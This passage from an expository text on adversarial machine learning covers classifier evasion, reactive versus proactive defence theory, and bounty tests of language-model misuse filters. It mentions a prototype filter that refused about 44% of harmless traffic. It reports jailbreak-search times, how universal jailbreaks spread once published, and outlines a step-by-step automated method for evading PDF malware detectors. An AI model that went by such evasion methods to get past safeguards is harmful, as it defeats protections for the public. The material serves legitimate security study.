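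The model also treats F and R as separate quantities that the designer can change independently. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) make a similar distinction in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*. Proactive security increases the effort needed to defeat the classifier, and reactive security shortens the time from an attack to its repair. They compare this to protecting a precious object with thicker walls or a better alarm. But their experiments suggest a classifier that is harder to evade can also be harder to repair.

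### When a stricter classifier is harder to repair

The reasoning starts from a strict classifier, which accepts only inputs very similar to its legitimate training examples. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features and the only legitimate example has "yes" for all of them. A classifier that requires all ten accepts one random input in 1,024, while one that checks a single feature accepts half. However, the only attack that can beat the strict classifier is identical to the legitimate example, so the designer cannot retrain the classifier to separate them without finding new features. A random attack that beats the simple classifier has only a 1 in 512 chance of matching the legitimate example on the other nine features.

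Sethi and colleagues tested this with a simulated attacker who submits inputs, sees only whether the classifier accepts them, and generates attacks that resemble the accepted ones. They compared a strict one-class classifier, trained only on legitimate examples, with an ordinary one trained on both legitimate and attack examples. Of the three data sets, one recorded mouse movements, which websites can use to tell people from automated programs, and the other two were artificial.

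They also measured how easily a designer would notice the attacks that got through. They trained 50 linear classifiers, each on a random half of the features, and counted a successful attack as suspicious if no more than about three quarters of the classifiers agreed on its label. The classifiers disagree about an attack that imitates legitimate inputs in only some features.

| Data | Classifier | Attacks that got through | Share of these that looked suspicious |
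| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial, 2 features | strict | 56% | 0% |
| Artificial, 2 features | ordinary | 89% | 85% |
| Artificial, 10 features | strict | 4% | 0% |
| Artificial, 10 features | ordinary | 99% | 28% |
| Mouse movements | strict | 88% | 0% |
| Mouse movements | ordinary | 99% | 14% |

The strict classifier stopped more attacks on every data set, but none of the attacks that got through looked suspicious. Suppose that, in the illustrative model, hardening raises the search time from 5 days to 20 but also raises the repair time from 10 days to 40. The classifier is still beaten 67% of the time, because there are about six rounds a year instead of 24 but each successful attack lasts four times as long.

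Sethi and colleagues attacked an ensemble of 50 linear classifiers, each using half the features, on five data sets. Although the ensemble spread the decision over many features, it was about as easy to evade as a single linear classifier. A more careful attacker then discarded any accepted input that was doubtful according to classifiers it had trained on its probing results. This attacker succeeded more than 99% of the time on every data set. The share of successful attacks that looked suspicious fell from 62% to 19% on the phishing website data and from 19% to 0.2% on the mouse movement data.

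Another defence gave partly random answers to confuse the attacker. This reduced the attack's success rate by an average of 22.9%, but the attacker recovered most of the loss by submitting each trial input five times and keeping only those that the classifier accepted every time. The randomness therefore mainly multiplied the number of queries by five.

The researchers proposed training the classifier on a random half of the features and keeping the rest in reserve, because probing cannot reveal the importance of features that the classifier does not use. This lowered ordinary accuracy by less than five percentage points, but about 99% of attacks still got through. More of them looked suspicious, though, with the share rising from 19% to 56% on the phishing data. The designer could then switch to a second classifier trained on the reserved features, which caught between 33% and 68% of the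 attacks, depending on the data set. The reserve probably works only once, because an attacker can start probing the second classifier as soon as the designer deploys it.

These results are a warning about strict classifiers more than about adversarial training, which Sethi and colleagues did not test. They measured how suspicious the attacks looked, but not how long a designer took to detect attacks or repair the classifier. Their attacker also lost nothing by imitating legitimate inputs. This is realistic for a program that only has to move a mouse like a person, but much less so for a spammer, because although a spam email with exactly the same words as a genuine one is hard to detect, it doesn't advertise anything.

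The ensemble result also assumes that the attacker has a particular message to preserve. An attacker who will accept any input that gets through has no such message, so it doesn't matter how many features have to change. In Lowd and Meek's terms, every input has the same cost for this attacker, so the legitimate email they start with is already an optimal attack.

### Hours spent on defeating misuse filters

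Direct measurements of attackers' time are rare, and the best ones come from tests of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use classifiers to stop these models from helping with dangerous tasks like making chemical or biological weapons, and pay testers to try to get past the classifiers. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the forbidden questions in a subject, so finding one removes most of the protection for that subject.

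*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trained partly on simulated attacks. A language model wrote forbidden and harmless examples from a list of rules. The researchers then varied these examples and had a language model generate new attacks from descriptions of known ones. Over two months, 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (uncertainty range 3,242 to 7,417) trying to break a prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, so its resistance came partly from blocking too much, including harmless requests.

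Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article, describes a week in February 2025 when the company opened a system guarded by such filters to the public. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

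The attackers spent thousands of hours in total but took less than a week, because hundreds of them were searching at once. The average participant spent about 11 hours. The test favoured the attackers because an automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not repair the filters during the week. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which changed the incentive to succeed.

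Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report similar tests of four successive filters at Anthropic. They call a flaw high-risk if it yields answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. A universal jailbreak gets such answers to all eight. The last column gives the share of ordinary traffic that each filter refused.

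| Filter | Queries by testers | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Reported time to find one | Traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average, for a universal jailbreak | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours, for the universal jailbreak | 0.038% |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | none | 33 hours on average, for a high-risk flaw | 0.036% |
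| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | none | 30 hours, for the high-risk flaw | 0.050% |

The rise from 27 to 100 hours suggests that a universal jailbreak became almost four times as hard to find, without the filter refusing more harmless requests. But the 100-hour figure comes from a single discovery. Expert testers outside the payment programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

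Cunningham and colleagues prefer to measure flaws per query, which fell from about 19 per million for the separate filters to 5 per million for the final version. The evidence that the final version improved on the two-stage version is weak. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 high-risk flaws on average, so a final version that was no better would have shown one flaw or none about half the time. The bounties, half of the questions and the language models behind the filters also changed between tests.

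The reported hours also count only the work of testers who succeeded. The tester who found the one flaw in the final version spent 30 hours, but all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that version. An attacker who cannot tell in advance which line of search will succeed should expect to need closer to 1,736 hours, though an unusually skilled attacker might need only 30.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured lost value, the fourth kind of effort. They asked Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions while using two attacks that had worked on the separate filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so the first attack left the model little better than chance. The researchers expect attackers to find ways to lose less accuracy.

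### Whether simulation caused the delay

None of these tests compared two filters that differed only in whether they had learned from simulated attacks. The important change from the separate filters to the single one was that the classifier could read an answer together with the request that led to it. Cunningham and colleagues reused the type of classifier they had trained to judge requests and gave it no special training for the new task. Training on simulated attacks therefore probably does not explain the improvement. Simulation did contribute in a broader sense, because testers acting as attackers exposed the weaknesses that led to the redesign.

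Sharma and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the training data. When they varied their training examples in more ways, including with known jailbreaking techniques, the filters generally caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. But they measured this on a prepared set of attacks, so the result cannot be converted into hours of an attacker's time.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, also credits several changes at once. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, timed its experts on two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one and more than seven hours on the other. The report links such progress to better safety training, added monitoring such as Anthropic's filters, and developers finding and repairing jailbreaks faster.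 In the illustrative model, some of these changes lengthen the search and others shorten the repair.

Progress has also been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the leader of the institute's testing team, said that jailbreaks took five hours to find for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In May 2026 the same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The subjects and models differ too much for these figures to form a trend. But by its December report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and several took an expert less than a working day to find.

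### The cost of copying an attack

The institute's times of 10 minutes and seven hours are hard to compare directly, because the tester found and applied a public attack on the easier system but had to develop a new one on the harder system. The 10 minutes are therefore mainly the time it took to copy someone else's work, not to search for a new attack.

This difference matters because only one attacker has to do the search. Suppose one person spends seven hours finding an attack and publishes it, and 99 others each spend 10 minutes applying it. The average effort is about 14 minutes per attacker. If hardening doubles the search to 14 hours, the average rises only to about 18 minutes. Hardening still delays the first attack, but it does little to slow the people who then copy it. Spammers can share their discoveries in the same way, since a word that lowers one email's score on a linear filter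 lowers every other email's score by the same amount.

Attackers can copy a published attack until the designer blocks it. After that, later attackers have to find a variation that still works or wait for someone else to find one. The repair must cover more than the exact version the designer saw, or a small change will make the attack work again.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot make such a repair, because anyone can download the parameters and keep their own copy. Users can also switch off any separate filter. The repair time is then unlimited, so the modelled share of time beaten approaches 100% however long the first search took. Hardening can still delay when the attack becomes available. The institute calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare for misuse that the safeguards will eventually fail to prevent.

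## Can a defender who only reacts do just as well?

In the illustrative model of search time and repair time, repairing a classifier four times as fast gave users the same protection as making the attacker search four times as long. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) make a stronger case for reacting in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*. They prove that a defender who simulates no attacks, and only shifts resources in response to past ones, can do almost as well as the best fixed defence anyone could have prepared in advance.

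The defender here is a company's head of security deciding where to spend money, not a designer training a classifier. The result has to be adapted before it applies to spam filters or malware detectors, and some of its assumptions fit them badly.

### A budget spread over attack routes

The model is a graph, a set of points joined by arrows called edges. Each point is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step the attacker can take from one state to another. An attack is a route from a fixed starting point, and the attacker collects a reward at each point on it.

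The defender has a budget B to divide among the edges. If the defender spends d(e) on edge e, an attacker who uses that edge pays d(e)/w(e), where w(e) is the edge's attack surface, which is larger for steps that are harder to defend. The attacker's profit is the total reward on the route minus the total cost. Spending makes a route more expensive but never closes it completely, in the hope that attackers who earn too little will go elsewhere.

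For a spam filter, the attack routes might be misspelled words, padding with innocent text, images and QR codes, each represented by one edge. The budget would be the hours analysts can spend on countermeasures.

The two sides play for T rounds. In each round the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and picks a route, and the defender then learns which one. In Barth and colleagues' model, the attacker knows the defender's whole strategy and need not be rational. The reactive defender starts without knowing the routes or the rewards.

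### Shifting the budget towards attacked routes

The defender spends nothing before the first attack. After each attack, the defender counts how often attackers have used each known edge, and gives edge e a share of the budget proportional to

(1/β)^(nₑ/wₑ),

where nₑ is the count, wₑ is the attack surface and β is a number between 0 and 1. With two routes of attack surface 1 and β fixed at one half, each attack doubles the weight of the route it used. After three attacks on route A and one on route B, the weights are 2³ = 8 and 2¹ = 2, so A gets 80% of the budget and B gets 20%. If the attacks come in the order A, B, A, A, the game goes like this:

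| Attack | Route | Attacker pays | Budget afterwards, A / B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 0 | 100% / 0% |
| 2 | B | 0 | 50% / 50% |
| 3 | A | 0.50B | 67% / 33% |
| 4 | A | 0.67B | 80% / 20% |

The first attack on each route is free, because the defender spends nothing on routes that nobody has used yet.

Shifting the budget gradually is important. If a defender always moves the whole budget to the route attacked last, an attacker who alternates between the two routes never pays anything. Against the rule with β at one half, the same attacker pays 0.50B and 0.33B in turn once both routes are known, or about 0.42B on average. A fixed even split would cost the attacker 0.50B each time, so the rule does slightly worse than the even split but much better than moving the whole budget after each attack.

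In the theorem, β moves towards 1 as attacks accumulate, so each new attack shifts less money. With two known routes, β is about 0.66 after four attacks and 0.90 after 100. If one route has been attacked two more times than the other, the money is therefore split 70/30 after four attacks, but only 56/44 after 100.

Barth and colleagues advise security chiefs to discount older attacks exponentially, but the rule they analysed gives the first attack as much weight as the latest. A filter team that followed the rule exactly would still be budgeting for attacks that spammers gave up years ago.

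### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares the attacker's average profit against the reactive rule with the average profit the same attacks would have made against any fixed division of the budget. The first exceeds the second by at most

B √(ln m / 2T) + B (ln m + v)/T,

where m is the number of edges and v is the average of 1/w over all of them. The same attacks earn the same rewards whatever the defence, so the two profits differ only in what the attacker had to pay. The term Bv/T covers the free first attacks, and the rest is the price of learning which routes the attacker prefers. Everything shrinks as T grows, so in the long run the attacker does no better against the reactive defender than against the best fixed defence.

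How long that takes depends on the numbers. For 100 single-edge routes with attack surface 1, the bound is:

| Rounds | Largest possible gap in average profit |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.04B |
| 100 | 0.21B |
| 1,000 | 0.054B |
| 10,000 | 0.016B |

No attack on a single edge of this kind can cost more than the budget, B. After 10 rounds the theorem guarantees nothing, since a defender who never spent any money would also satisfy it. After 1,000 rounds the gap is about 0.05B. The number of routes matters much less than the number of rounds. With 10,000 routes instead of 100, the gap after 1,000 rounds is only 0.078B.

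Whether 0.054B is small depends on what the attacker does. If half of the 1,000 attacks use one route, the best fixed defence puts the whole budget there and costs the attacker 0.5B on average. The reactive defender is guaranteed to cost the attacker at least 0.446B, which is nearly as much. But if the attacks are spread evenly over all 100 routes, the best fixed defence costs the attacker only 0.01B on average, and even a defence that costs the attacker nothing comes within 0.054B of that.

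Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for the attacker's return, meaning total reward divided by total cost. For the same 100 routes, their stated condition requires about 16 million rounds to guarantee that the return is at most double the return against the best fixed defence. That condition is very cautious, since combining their profit bound with the minimum cost that the best fixed defence imposes on an attacker, B/100, gives about 95,000 rounds.

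The defender can redivide the budget once per round. A team that does this weekly would take about 19 years to complete 1,000 rounds. Counting every spam email as a separate attack doesn't shorten this much, because Barth and colleagues treat several attackers in one round as a single attacker who chooses at random. The theorem therefore suits automatic adjustments better than staffing decisions.

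They also show that no reactive rule can do much better. Suppose there are two routes and the attacker tosses a coin each round to choose between them. Past attacks then don't help predict the next one, and any reactive defender imposes an average cost of at most B/2. Over 1,000 rounds, though, one route will by chance receive about 25 more attacks than the other, and a defender who had put everything on that route from the start would have imposed about 0.513B. The theorem allows a gap of 0.020B between the two defenders in this case, and the coin-tossing attacker produces a gap of about 0.013B, so there is little room for improvement.

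The proactive defender in that example has to know the coin tosses in advance. Throughout the paper, the proactive defender may know every route, every reward and even the attacks to come, but it can never change how it divides its budget. Real proactive designers know much less, but they can run another simulation and repair the classifier again. Barth and colleagues say that their results stay qualitatively the same if the proactive defender may redivide its budget a fixed number of times.

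The best fixed defence can also be weak, in which case matching it is no great achievement. An attacker who uses a new route in each of 1,000 rounds incurs no cost against the reactive defender. The theorem still holds, because a fixed defence spread evenly over the 1,000 routes would have cost this attacker only a thousandth of B per round.

### When reaction does better

So far the proactive defender has known what the attacker wants. Barth and colleagues drop that assumption in a star-shaped example, where many targets each lie one step from the starting point. Suppose there are 100 targets with equal attack surfaces, only one of which is worth anything to the attacker. A proactive defender who doesn't know which one can only spend B/100 on each. The attacker's return is then 100 times what it would be against a defender who knew and spent all of B on the valuable target. In general, the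 factor is the number of targets.

The reactive defender loses the first attack and then puts the whole budget on the target that was hit, because that is the only attack route the defender knows. The attacker could draw the budget away by attacking worthless targets, but would earn nothing from those attacks.

Proactive defenders can also be wrong about whether attackers care about profit or return. In a second example, a defender with a budget of 9 assumes the attacker wants profit and spends it all on the more valuable of two routes, which leaves the attacker a profit of 1 on either route. An attacker who cares about return will take the undefended route, where the cost is zero and the return is infinite. The reactive rule is the same for both kinds of attacker, so a reactive defender doesn't have to guess.

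A third advantage of reacting is that attackers may not know about every flaw. If a software company finds five equally serious flaws in its own product, a proactive defender would work on all five equally. If attackers have found only one of them, a reactive defender would concentrate on that one.

*Toward an Evidence-based Design for Reactive Security Policies and Mechanisms* (Katz and Livshits, 2016) proposes a system that switches a defence off when there is no evidence that anyone is exploiting the weakness it covers, and on again if the attack returns. Katz and Livshits argue that attackers abandon old methods but defenders rarely retire old defences, so false alarms and overhead pile up. They simulated the system on attack signatures from Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, using records spanning about nine years. The false-alarm rate fell by about 20%, which removed roughly 9.2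 million false alarms, but the system missed a moderate number of attacks that the full set of signatures would have caught. The designer of a hardened classifier has a similar choice, because hardening often lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks.

### Would the attacker have behaved differently?

Oddly, the theorem replays the same attacks against both defenders. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object to this kind of comparison in general. The usual measure, regret, is the learner's loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice against the same sequence of moves. But an adaptive opponent chooses its moves in response to the learner and would have moved differently against someone else. Arora and colleagues propose measuring policy regret instead, which compares the learner's loss with what the fixed choice would have lost if the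 opponent had been responding to it.

Suppose a criminal gang tries one route in the first week. It returns every week if it meets no resistance, and leaves for good if it does. A proactive defender who has spent something on every route suffers one attack. A reactive defender has spent nothing before the first attack, so the gang meets no resistance and attacks every week for years. Ordinary regret can still be tiny, because it compares the reactive defender's losses with what the proactive defence would have lost to the same weekly attacks, even though most of them would never have happened under that defence.

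This objection only partly undermines the theorem. The comparison holds for every fixed defence, including the one that does best against a perfectly rational attacker. On average, no attacker can make much more from the reactive defender than the best possible attack would make against that defence. If the best proactive defence would have made every attack unprofitable, the gang earns almost nothing from its weekly attacks. That is real protection if attackers care about money. It is less comforting to the users whose data the gang steals every week, because the theorem limits the attacker's profit but does not directly limit the victims' losses.

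Arora and colleagues prove that no learner who sees only its own losses can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, because such an opponent can punish the learner forever for its first move. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the learner can succeed by keeping each choice for several rounds, so that the opponent's reaction has time to settle. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) raises the same objection to ordinary regret, calling it "inadequate for adaptive adversaries", and also assumes an opponent with limited memory.

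Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, use a fairer comparison for security games, where a defender decides how often to guard each of several targets and an attacker then picks the most attractive one. They compare the learning defender with the best fixed strategy against the same attackers, assuming each attacker would have chosen a target in response to that strategy. If the defender can identify each attacker's type afterwards, the total shortfall grows only as √T, as in Barth and colleagues' theorem. If the defender sees only which target the attacker hit, the shortfall grows as T^(2/3), so learning takes longer.

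Both guarantees require a list of the possible attacker types. Balcan and colleagues show that learning can fail completely without one. In their counterexample, a single guard divides time between two important targets, and an attack on a third target does no harm. Each attacker chooses the harmless target only if the guard's share of time at the first target falls within a certain interval. Each new attacker's interval is one half of the previous one, and the defender can't tell in advance which half. The defender therefore guesses wrong about half the time, however long the game goes on. In hindsight, one fixed division of the guard's time would have fallen inside every interval and lost nothing.

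This weakens the contrast between reacting and anticipating. Barth and colleagues' defender can do without a list of attackers only because the comparison replays old attacks. On the fairer comparison, a defender who wants a guarantee has to specify in advance what kinds of attacker might come, which is also a proactive designer's first step.

The most recent extension, *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), allows several attackers at once. The number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits can all change from round to round. The defender's shortfall still grows only as √T, even if the defender sees only the combined result of each round, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this rate in general. But the defender still has to know what each type of attacker gains from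 each target.

A patient attacker can also mislead a defender who learns from its behavior. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one guard protects two targets. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either, while the attacker gains 3 from the first and 1 from the second. A defender who knows the attacker's gains guards the first target three quarters of the time, and the attacker earns 0.75 on average. If the attacker behaves during the learning period as if both targets were worth 1, the defender learns to guard them equally. The attacker then hits the first target and earns 1.5 on average, and the defender's average loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

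Gan and colleagues prove that when the attacker lies optimally, the defender generally ends up with the worst-case strategy, which the defender could have worked out without watching any attacks. As a remedy, they suggest departing slightly from whatever strategy seems best. If the defender guards the second target 49% of the time instead of 50%, an attacker who claims to value both targets equally has to attack the second one to keep up the pretence, and earns only about 0.5. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general method for learning from opponents who accept losses now to mislead the learner for later gain.

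Barth and colleagues' theorem still holds when attackers use deception, because it covers any sequence of attacks and doesn't depend on inferring what the attacker wants. But deception weakens the lesson of the star example, because a defender who watches attacks learns the attacker's real target only if the attacker is unwilling to hide it.

### Do the assumptions hold for classifiers?

Barth and colleagues say their result requires that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move the budget without penalty. They also assume that the defender sees every attack. This last assumption is the hardest to justify for classifiers, because a successful evasion attack is one that the classifier has labelled legitimate, so nobody counts it unless a user complains or an analyst notices something odd.

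The designer mostly misses the attacks that work, which does more harm than missing attacks at random, since random misses would only slow the learning down. Suppose attackers use routes A and B equally often, and the designer notices every attack on A but only one in ten on B. After 40 attacks, the counts are 20 and 2. With β at one half, route A gets practically the whole budget and B is left almost undefended. If the attackers then switch entirely to B, it takes about 180 more attacks for the two counts to become equal. A proactive designer who knew nothing about the attackers would have split the budget evenly and done better.

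How bad this is depends on the application. Spam reaches people who can recognise and report it, so a mail provider sees a reasonable sample of what got through. Malware that steals passwords quietly may go unreported for months. And if the designer retrains the classifier on whatever it has accepted, attackers can use the retraining to poison it.

Some parts of the budget are easier to move than others. Computing time for retraining can go to any kind of attack, but an analyst who writes rules for text may be of little use against doctored images. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) studied learners who incur a fixed penalty each time they change their choice. The shortfall still grows as √T if the learner can see afterwards how every option would have done, but as roughly T^(2/3) if it sees only the result of the option it chose. Gan (2026), in *Optimal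 Bandits with Switching Costs*, has since settled the exact rate, which is lower by only a logarithmic factor.

Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the average shortfall falls to 1% after 10,000 rounds in the first case and after a million in the second. Barth and colleagues' defender is in the first case, because a defender who knows the attacker's route can work out what any other division of the budget would have cost the attacker. A designer who learns only about attacks on the channels the team is currently watching is closer to the second case. Undetected attacks and costly changes are therefore worse together than either is alone.

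The model's attack costs also fit classifiers poorly. Spending half as much on a defense always imposes half the cost on the attacker, but half of an OCR module doesn't stop half of the image spam. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of a single repair rises in steps, but argue that the increase looks smooth to a manager considering hundreds of repairs. More seriously, their attacker bears the full cost of an attack in every round. Someone who has found a way past a real classifier can usually reuse it with almost no extra effort until the designer repairs the classifier, and so can anyone who copies the method.

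Barth and colleagues concede that reaction is "ill-suited" to catastrophic attacks, because there is no next round in which to use what the defender has learned. In their model, the first attack along each route meets no defense. This is tolerable for a spam filter, where the first few thousand messages of a new kind are a nuisance, but not for a filter meant to keep a language model from explaining how to make a biological weapon, if one complete answer could be enough.

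Biggio and Roli, who favour the proactive approach, accept that in some applications reactive strategies "may be even more convenient and effective" than purely proactive ones. Their main objection is that reaction cannot prevent attacks that nobody has seen before. For spam, this limitation may be acceptable, since users report much of what gets through and designers can retrain a filter quickly. Designers have much less reason to wait for the first attack when attackers stay hidden or need to succeed only once.

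## What happens when the simulated attacks are too weak?

A designer who can't wait for the first attack has to rely on simulation. Even with perfect knowledge, a simulated attacker that searches badly can make a classifier look much more secure than it is. A successful simulated attack proves that the classifier has a weakness, but a failed one may show only that the search was poor. The designer may then deploy a vulnerable classifier with more confidence than if nobody had tested it.

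### A PDF detector that seemed almost impossible to evade

*Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) presented a detector that classified PDF files by how they were organised, without using their text or scripts. A PDF is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts, and the detector checked which of 6,087 paths through that tree were present. Its classifier was a nonlinear SVM with the same kind of similarity measure as the intrusion detector that Biggio and colleagues poisoned. In ordinary cross-validation, it labelled 99.96% of nearly 130,000 files correctly.

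The researchers then simulated an evasion attack. Their attacker knew the whole classifier but could only add content to a malicious file. They took the harmless file that the detector accepted most confidently and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. The detector missed 30 malicious files, up from 28 before the attack. The paper gives this increase as a success rate of 0.025%, although two files in 5,000 is 0.04%. The attack succeeded about half the time against a linear classifier with the same features.

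Šrndić and Laskov called this the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack", meaning an attack that imitates legitimate inputs. They could not rigorously explain the detector's resistance, but suspected that the nonlinear calculation hid each feature's effect from the attacker.

Copying everything from a legitimate email is a poor test of a nonlinear classifier. Suppose the six-word filter adds 4 points whenever "pills" and "thesis" occur together. An email with only "pills" scores 2. If the spammer copies both "meeting" and "thesis" from a legitimate email, the score stays at 2 (2 − 3 − 1 + 4) and the filter still blocks the message. Copying "meeting" alone lowers the score to −1, and the message gets through. A tester who only tried copying everything would wrongly conclude that the filter resists imitation.

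The 2013 paper also hinted that the detector was less secure than the simulation suggested. In a ten-week trial on newly collected files, with weekly retraining, the detector missed 1,842 malicious files in one week. They all had the same structure, so the detector treated them as copies of a single file, which fell just on the harmless side of the boundary. It caught them in later weeks, once they were in the training data.

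### Attacks designed for nonlinear classifiers

Biggio and Roli recall reading the 2013 result and wondering what would happen if someone designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier. The gradient reveals the information that the nonlinear calculation was supposed to hide. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, used the gradient to attack detectors that counted keywords in PDF files.

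As in the earlier test, the attacker could only add content. Adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear SVM. Nonlinear SVMs were harder to evade, but the attack succeeded against them too. In the same year, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, started instead with a harmless PDF and hid an attack inside it, which easily defeated detectors that relied on structure.

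In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, a public online detector in which 1,000 decision trees vote on each file. They could alter only 68 of its 202 features, and they made the task harder by using 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data. One of their attacks was again imitation, but this time they tried 30 harmless files as models for each malicious one and kept the version that did best against a classifier of their own. The other was the gradient attack, which they ran on a surrogate SVM.

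Before the attacks, all of PDFrate's trees voted "malicious" for 97 of the 100 files. Afterwards, the median share of "malicious" votes was between 28% and 42%, depending on the attack and on what the attacker knew. If PDFrate had required half the votes to block a file, at least about three quarters of the altered files would have got through in five of the six tests.

To counter evasion, PDFrate's designers proposed training it on simulated attacks, which replaced the values of the most important features with random values typical of harmless files. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this training stopped the simulated attack, but the hardened classifier's accuracy was below 10% against their own imitation attack. They also found that the simulated attack worked mainly on lists of feature values and hardly at all on real PDFs, because changing one feature of a file shifts others.

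Neither of these studies attacked the 2013 detector itself, which its designers later named Hidost. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, did so with a program that needed no gradient. It worked as follows:

1. Make random changes to a malicious PDF by deleting objects, or by inserting or substituting objects from harmless files.
2. Open each variant in an isolated virtual machine to check that it still carries out its attack.
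3. Keep the working variants that the detector scores as least suspicious.
4. Change these again, and repeat until one gets through.

The program evaded Hidost with all 500 malicious files in about two days on one desktop computer, or roughly five minutes per file. It also evaded a copy of PDFrate with all 500 files in just under six days.

| Attack | Classifier | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy one harmless file, 2013 | Hidost | 2 more files missed out of 5,000 |
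| Copy one harmless file, 2013 | linear, same features | about 50% success |
| Gradient, 2013 | linear, keyword counts | nearly always succeeds after 5 to 10 additions |
| Imitation or gradient, 2014 | PDFrate | about 75% or more would pass in five of six tests |
| Automated search, 2016 | Hidost | 500 of 500 evaded |
| Automated search, 2016 | copy of PDFrate | 500 of 500 evaded |

Xu and colleagues' attacker saw only the detector's scores, so it knew much less than the attacker in the 2013 test. Unlike the earlier attacker, it could also delete content. But 761 of the 2,859 successful variants against Hidost only added content, so the ban on deletions can't fully explain the earlier result. Šrndić and Laskov's simulation did not find attacks that worked within the limits they had set.

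### Hidden gradients

Gradient attacks can fail in a similar way. In the 2013 experiments by Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than SVMs because the networks' scores were almost flat around most malicious files. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added the term that rewards resemblance to legitimate files, the search had a direction to follow and evaded the same networks much more often.

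Researchers say that a defence hides, masks or obfuscates gradients when it disables the search in this way but leaves the misclassified inputs in place. A designer can do this to the original six-word filter without making it any safer. Suppose the filter converts its score s into a probability of spam,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)),

and the simulated attacker follows the gradient of p. That gradient is the gradient of s multiplied by p(1 − p). For the email that scores 6, p(1 − p) is about 0.0025, which is small but usable. Now suppose the designer multiplies every weight and the constant by 10. Each email gets the same label as before, but this one scores 60, and p(1 − p) is about 10⁻²⁶. An ordinary computer rounds p to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0.

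The search can't take its first step, so the filter appears secure in the test. But hiding "pills" and adding "meeting" still defeats the filter, and an attacker who follows s instead of p finds these changes immediately.

Defences can hide gradients by other means, often without the designer intending it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three. A defence may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, which changes the gradient on every run. Or it may put an input through so many rounds of calculation that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use. Attackers can often replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, average the gradient over many random runs, or work out the attack on a surrogate classifier.

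One sign that a simulated attack is too weak, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) points out, is that attackers who can't see inside the classifier succeed where attackers with full knowledge fail. Extra knowledge can't hurt an attacker who uses it well, so the full-knowledge attack must be faulty. Researchers later began to treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every case, so a defence that shows none of the signs may still be hiding its gradients.

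### The record of published defences

Hidden gradients were common in defences for image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were claimed to be secure against attackers with full knowledge, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers developed ways around each of the three kinds of hidden gradient. Combining weak defences had not helped much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that attacks designed for the combinations could defeat them with small changes to the images.

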